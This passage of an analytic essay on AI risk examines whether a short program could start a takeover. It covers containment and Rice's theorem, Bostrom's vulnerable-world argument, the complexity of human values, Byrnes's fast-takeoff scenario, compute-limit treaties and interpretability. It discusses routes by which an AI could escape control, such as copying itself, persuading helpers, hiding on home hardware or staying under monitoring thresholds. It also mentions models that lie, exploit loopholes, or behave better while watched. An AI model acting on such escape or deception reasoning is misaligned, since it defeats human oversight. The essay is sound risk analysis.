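The proposal also depends on the hardware, because a gaming computer that someone already owns will run a program whether or not the program carries a proof. If a seed could work on ordinary hardware, the computer's owner could ignore the scheme, unless all the machines the seed later needed to reach were protected.

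### Does a theorem rule out containment?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) that nobody can write a program that reliably contains a superintelligence. Their proof concerns a checker that could tell whether running any given program on any given input would harm people. Such a checker would solve the halting problem, for the same reason that the previous section's checker for programs that send files would.

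This is Rice's theorem applied to harm, and it has the same limits. A checker can still approve the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. If its definition of harm is right, it would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block some harmless ones. The theorem makes those mistaken blocks unavoidable, and people may be willing to accept them. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware would work this way.

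The proof also applies to spreadsheets that can run small programs, so it has little to do with superintelligence in particular. No checker can correctly sort every possible spreadsheet of this kind into harmful and harmless. People use spreadsheets anyway because they only need to trust the ones they open.

A worst-case theorem also doesn't settle what will happen with one particular seed. Its programmers might design it so that they can prove how it will behave, or they might limit its running time or cut off its power without predicting anything about it. Those measures could fail if the seed copied itself elsewhere or persuaded someone to help it, but the halting problem is irrelevant to whether it would succeed.

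### What the program optimizes

Wyeth concludes in *Glass box learners want to be black box* that safety must be "a design property of the algorithm". A safe algorithm has to optimize something that is safe to optimize, and he thinks a complicated algorithm with the same target may be about as safe as a simple one.

Wyeth is clearly right that a short program isn't safe just because it is short, since its goal can change while its length stays the same. Suppose a short program learns chess by playing against itself, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. If we swap the two numbers, the code stays the same length, but the program learns to lose. The AIXI formula is also the same length whether the reward comes from curing diseases or from spreading them.

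Keeping the target the same and changing the program is a harder test. Because of inner optimization, two programs that train on the same reward can produce models with different goals. Wyeth recognizes this problem. A language model's initial training code optimizes it to predict the next piece of text, but he thinks it isn't quite right to say that the model does only that. His claim must therefore be about what the finished system optimizes, and a short training program doesn't necessarily make that easier to identify.

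The claim also leaves out limits on what a system can do. A chess program that can only output legal moves to a screen is fairly harmless, whether its goal is to win or lose. A seed with the same goal and an internet connection might take over other computers to calculate better moves.

Length still matters indirectly. Someone checking a short program has fewer places to look for a swapped number or a gap in its restrictions, and may be able to prove that it has neither. But if the program can rewrite the code they checked, or build a successor that doesn't use that code, they also need to prove that the restrictions will carry over.

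## What follows for arguments about AI risk

Several arguments about AI risk use the claim that a short program could start a technological takeover. None of their conclusions follows from this claim alone, and someone who accepts it can reasonably reject the arguments' other premises.

### From existence to danger

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

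Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction during a walk in 1933. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. Governments couldn't have removed all the glass and metal, and a few people would have used them to destroy cities.

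Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

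"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", by Nick Bostrom, counts ideas as technology, so a program could be what the paper calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The paper imagines a nuclear weapon that people could make at home from glass, metal and a source of electricity. If a short program could start a takeover, ordinary computers would be like the glass and metal, too common for anyone to remove. The argument that a short program poses this risk needs six premises.

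1. A short program exists that would start a takeover, given unlimited time and memory. (This is the weakest form of the claim.)
2. It would run fast enough on ordinary hardware. (This is a stronger form of the claim.)
3. Someone will find it.
4. Someone who has it will run it.
5. Nobody will stop it in time.
6. The takeover will devastate civilization.

As an illustration, if each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of devastation is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. If someone proved that the program exists and runs on ordinary hardware, the chance would rise to $0.8^4$, or about 41%. That is a large increase, but most of the uncertainty is in the other four premises.

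The premise that someone would run the program is probably the easiest to defend. Only one person would need to run a seed once, whereas easy nuclear bombs would devastate civilization only if hundreds of people each destroyed a city. Bostrom discusses a similar case in which five semi-skilled people could, in a year, make a germ that kills billions after a single release. He thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

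The person who runs a seed wouldn't need to want destruction, since they might expect it to cure diseases or make them rich. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that cause devastation by accident. He mentions a 1954 American bomb test that scientists calculated would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Someone who knew every line of a seed could misjudge its effects just as badly.

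### Will anyone find it?

The existence of a seed gives little reason to expect that someone will find one. In Bostrom's picture, people who keep drawing balls from the urn eventually reach the black one. That seems reasonable if the urn is small, but this urn holds every possible one-megabyte file. The blind search described earlier would fall far short of that length, so people will never draw most of the balls.

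The expectation would be more reasonable if seeds were common, as copying programs turned out to be common among random 64-byte files. It would also be more reasonable if an unfinished seed were already useful, because people would then have a reason to keep improving it. If a program does nothing interesting until every part is right, people can't find it by getting gradually closer, just as they can't find a password that way.

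A powerful AI might find a program that people can't. Yudkowsky's remark about the 286 is an example, since he imagined a superintelligence writing the mind that would run on it. But if only a superintelligence can write the program, the superintelligence would have to exist first, and it would be the more urgent danger. The short program would still matter because the superintelligence would be much harder to remove if a capable version of it could hide on any old computer.

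### Short abilities and long values

Another argument starts from the premise that a program may need little code to be capable, while a full description of what people value is probably long.

1. A short program can be highly capable. (This is the claim.)
2. A program that pursues human values must contain a description of them, or of how to find them.
3. That description is long.
4. So the shortest capable program probably doesn't pursue human values.
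5. People will run that program, or one chosen in much the same way.
6. A highly capable program that doesn't pursue human values will take over and do great harm.

If a search favours short programs as strongly as AIXI's formula does, adding just 125 bytes about values to a program would reduce its weight by a factor of about $10^{301}$.

Nobody knows how long the description would have to be. In an online discussion of the smallest possible seed, one participant suggested that a friendly superintelligence, meaning one whose goals are good for people, should need no more information than all human brains contain, and that this information could probably be compressed a lot. That upper limit is enormous, since eight billion brains with $10^{14}$ synapses each would hold $8\times10^{23}$ bytes at one byte per synapse.

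Another participant replied that the limit was still wrong, because a copy of everyone's brain doesn't include instructions for what to do with it. The program would also need a definition of friendliness, so the limit should be roughly

$$K(\text{friendly AI}) \le K(\text{all brains}) + K(\text{an AI that derives its goal from them properly})$$

The first participant suggested using the information to run copies of the brains on computers and having the copies do the research. The other answered that this was an optimistic prediction about people and not an upper limit. He also said nobody had a good answer for how to combine different people's wishes, which he considered the hardest part.

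Someone else pointed out that a friendly AI would need to start with only enough information to recognize people and work out its values from them, not the contents of any brain. So the complexity of human values $v$ may be large while their conditional complexity, $K(v \mid \text{the world})$, is small. A program that could take over would probably have to learn a lot about what people want anyway, to predict them. The extra code to make it friendly would only have to turn that knowledge into the program's goal.

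This is a good reply to the premise that the description must be long, but a short description can still be hard to write. "Do what people would want if they thought about it carefully" is 60 characters long, and nobody knows how to express it in code. "Do whatever makes people say they are satisfied" is shorter, but a capable program could achieve it by threatening everyone.

The premise about which program people will run is also doubtful. Storage is cheap, so developers who knew what to write could add a hundred megabytes about human values to a one-megabyte program. The extra length matters only if the program comes from a process that favours short programs, such as the search for a superintelligence described earlier.

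Language models are a partial test of whether people can point a system at values it has learned. Gyges explains in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that a model learning to predict an argument between Alice and Bob has to keep track of what each is like. Developers then train the model on examples of a well-behaved assistant until it mostly behaves like one. This approach works at least to a useful degree, without anyone having to write out a full description of human values.

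Developers can't reliably make AI models behave as intended. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that people can fairly easily get leading models to produce things that their developers try to prevent. Models also lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite developers' efforts to stop them. These failures don't seem to come mainly from ignorance of what people want, which suggests that making a system care about human values is harder than getting it to learn them. But people can still correct or switch off these models, so neither their failures nor their usual good behaviour shows what a system would do if it could take over.

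### A brain in a box in a basement

A takeover could be quick and private only if the program needed little hardware. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) defends a scenario of this kind, in which a small team works on an obscure type of AI that seems unimpressive, and the AI then becomes a superintelligence too quickly for the rest of the world to prepare. He says most AI safety researchers consider this scenario extremely unlikely or already disproved.

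1. There is an undiscovered learning algorithm with a fairly simple core that is far better than today's. (This is close to the claim.)
2. It needs very little computing, for training as well as for running. (This is the claim about ordinary hardware, extended to training.)
3. Once it does anything impressive, very little further research separates it from superintelligence.
4. So a small group could create a superintelligence before anyone else could respond.

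Byrnes's evidence for the simple core is the human cortex, which he describes as more or less a single learning algorithm in 100 million repeating units. People used it to invent farming, computers and rockets, although evolution never selected them for any of these. He thinks language models lack this core and will never become superintelligent, but he doesn't argue for that in the essay. Readers who expect language models to reach superintelligence first have less reason to accept the rest of his argument.

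One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes accepts that late breakthroughs of this size are rare, but he mentions Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as ideas that could have come much earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture with a million-dollar prize, which may have an elegant proof that nobody has found. These examples show that a simple idea can stay undiscovered for a long time, but they aren't evidence that this algorithm exists.

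Byrnes estimates that the remaining research would take only 0 to 30 person-years. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, the same gap takes millions of person-years. Byrnes thinks the difference comes from imitation. Language models become useful early by copying what people have written, while his algorithm would have to start from nothing, so most of the research would be done by the time it became useful. He compares his algorithm to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human player and very little more to get far beyond it.

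He expects the whole change to take at most about two years, and possibly just one training run. He also expects people to shorten training to a couple of weeks by running it on many chips at once. At the earlier figure of $10^{23}$ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning, training that fast would take about a thousand gaming cards. If a well-written program needs only a hundredth of the brain's computation, as he guesses, ten cards would be enough. Self-improvement might speed up the change further, but his scenario doesn't depend on it.

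Paul Christiano expects a much smoother change, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He thinks advantages such as copying a mind or running it faster would help weaker systems first, so people would see AI improve gradually. Byrnes replies that something would have to keep the algorithm short of superintelligence while still letting it do impressive things, and he can't think of what that would be.

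If he is wrong about hardware, computing power could easily limit it. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* expects better software to bring a 10-fold to 1,000-fold improvement before progress has to wait for slow and expensive hardware changes, but still worries about a roughly hundredfold improvement within 6 to 12 months. Another objects that smooth progress doesn't rule out a sudden takeover, because human brains are subject to the same physical limits as chimpanzee brains, yet humans left chimpanzees far behind.

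A short algorithm is compatible with either view. The code that trains a transformer is short, yet the best language models have needed huge data centres. A program like that could start a takeover only from a data centre, where other people could see the building and the electricity bill. A large trained model that runs on a few gaming graphics cards would be easier to hide, though it isn't a short program in any interesting sense.

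### Limits on hardware and research

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. It would also ban keeping more computing power than that of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these data-centre chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025.

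Better algorithms would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies this rate to an ability that requires exactly $10^{24}$ FLOP when the treaty begins.

| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP needed for the same result | Time on one RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10^{24}$ | about 380 years |
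| 2 | $1.1\times10^{23}$ | about 42 years |
| 4 | $1.2\times10^{22}$ | about 5 years |
| 6 | $1.4\times10^{21}$ | about 6 months |

Soon after the fourth year, anyone could get this result without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of progress at the usual rate. They accept that their treaty would not work against a new kind of AI that needs far less computing.

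Limits on training compute and hardware might not cover Byrnes's algorithm. A training run would need approval at $10^{23}$ FLOP but not at $10^{21}$, and a thousand gaming cards in one place would exceed the hardware limit, while ten would be well within it. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could train such a system once the method was known, so he thinks monitoring data centres would help only slightly.

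Governments could lower the limits. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower them as algorithms improve. But if the limits keep falling, they will eventually cover home computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) aims to exempt these, unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous AI needs very little computing. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

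*Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?* discusses how low a limit on computer hardware would have to be to prevent dangerous AI. Its author guesses that 64 kilobytes of code could hold a program for training and running a transformer, as well as a simple simulation of physics, and that a dangerous AI might need no more code than that. He considers a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, almost certainly safe if it has no network connection, because its memory can't hold a normal human vocabulary or a useful physical simulation. The condition matters because a program can break into other computers without either of those, as the 376-byte Slammer worm did. He thinks any of the ten fastest supercomputers could almost certainly run a superintelligence. Those machines are more than a trillion times faster than a Commodore 64, and nobody knows where in that range the danger begins. Because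 people can connect many small computers, he suggests setting the limit about a thousand times below whatever seems safe.

The alternative is to restrict research. Scher and colleagues dislike this but consider it necessary. They think it might be practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Their treaty would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to check what these people were working on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* also suggests training AI systems to refuse to help with such research, but says restrictions on research may not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades.

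Byrnes thinks a ban is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time, because the research he worries about is done by people who experiment with small models and publish the results. He adds that campaigns against language models may even help researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful, who can present their work as the safer alternative. A ban would also have Szilard's problem, because a rule that describes the banned algorithm more precisely gives more help to people who want to find it.

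Limits on data centres would still slow down any takeover that needs a data centre, and the estimates discussed earlier are far from ruling out such a takeover. But a government that relied on these limits alone would be betting that no program like Byrnes's exists, or that nobody will find one soon.

### "It is only a few hundred lines"

People sometimes skip all these questions and go straight from the length of the code to whether anyone understands the AI.

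1. The code that trains an AI is only a few hundred lines long. (This is true of some systems.)
2. Experts understand every line.
3. So experts understand the AI.

The premises are about the training code, but the conclusion is about the system that code produced. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) makes the same distinction for general readers, and Gyges adds that nobody can tell from reading the training code what poem a language model will write.

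Asking the model for an explanation doesn't solve the problem. Gyges describes language models that add numbers by a method like the clock method discussed earlier. When someone asks such a model how it got the answer, its explanation describes carrying the digits in the usual way instead.

Experts do not yet appear to have worked out how AI models think. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), reports that researchers who study the insides of models strongly disagreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes working out how models think as a task of "overriding importance", which suggests that he also considers it unsolved.

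### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares base a much larger argument on the difference between the code and the trained system. Lawfare quotes their statement that AI systems are "grown, not crafted".

1. Engineers write the code that trains an AI, but not the numbers that determine what it does.
2. So they can't directly choose its goals, or check them by reading those numbers.
3. Training will therefore probably give a superintelligence goals that its makers did not intend.
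4. A superintelligence with such goals will be able to take over, and everyone will die.

The argument doesn't depend on the program being short, because engineers would be in the same position if their training code filled a gigabyte. The claim about short programs affects only how widely the argument applies. If a megabyte of code and a desktop computer were enough, people could grow a dangerous AI at home as well as in a large company. The argument might not apply to an intelligent program that people wrote by hand, as Mayer hopes to do. But Byrnes's question about where such a program would keep its facts suggests that it would have to grow most of its knowledge too.

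Critics mostly attack the later steps. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that the weakest is the claim that a superintelligence would become powerful enough to kill everyone, and that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly underestimate how easily people could stay in control. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, finds that the book doesn't fully explain some of its premises.

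The first step seems right, and so does most of the second. The third needs more support, because people can influence something they grow without designing every part of it. Farmers bred docile cattle long before anyone knew about genes. But a farmer can watch a bull for years before trusting it, and the bull has no reason to behave better while being watched, whereas a superintelligence might have one.

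### "Nobody understands it, so nobody can control it"

Some people take "grown, not crafted" as proof that control is impossible.

1. Nobody understands the AI.
2. Nobody can control something that they don't understand.
3. So nobody can control the AI.

The fence and the proof checker described earlier show that the second premise is false as it stands. Gyges adds that doctors prescribe many medicines without knowing exactly how they act on molecules.

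A weaker and more believable premise is that people can't reliably control something much more capable than themselves unless they understand it. Doctors can trust a medicine that nobody fully understands because thousands of patients have already taken it, and because the medicine can't notice that it is in a trial. People can't test a takeover on a small group first. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can predict with any certainty how today's systems would act in situations unlike their training, and the first real opportunity to take over would be such a situation.

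Even this weaker premise allows some forms of control. Cutting a computer off from the network, for example, limits a weak program whether or not anyone understands it. But this works only as long as the program can't get around the limit, and the people who set the limit have to judge whether it could before they know how capable the program will become.
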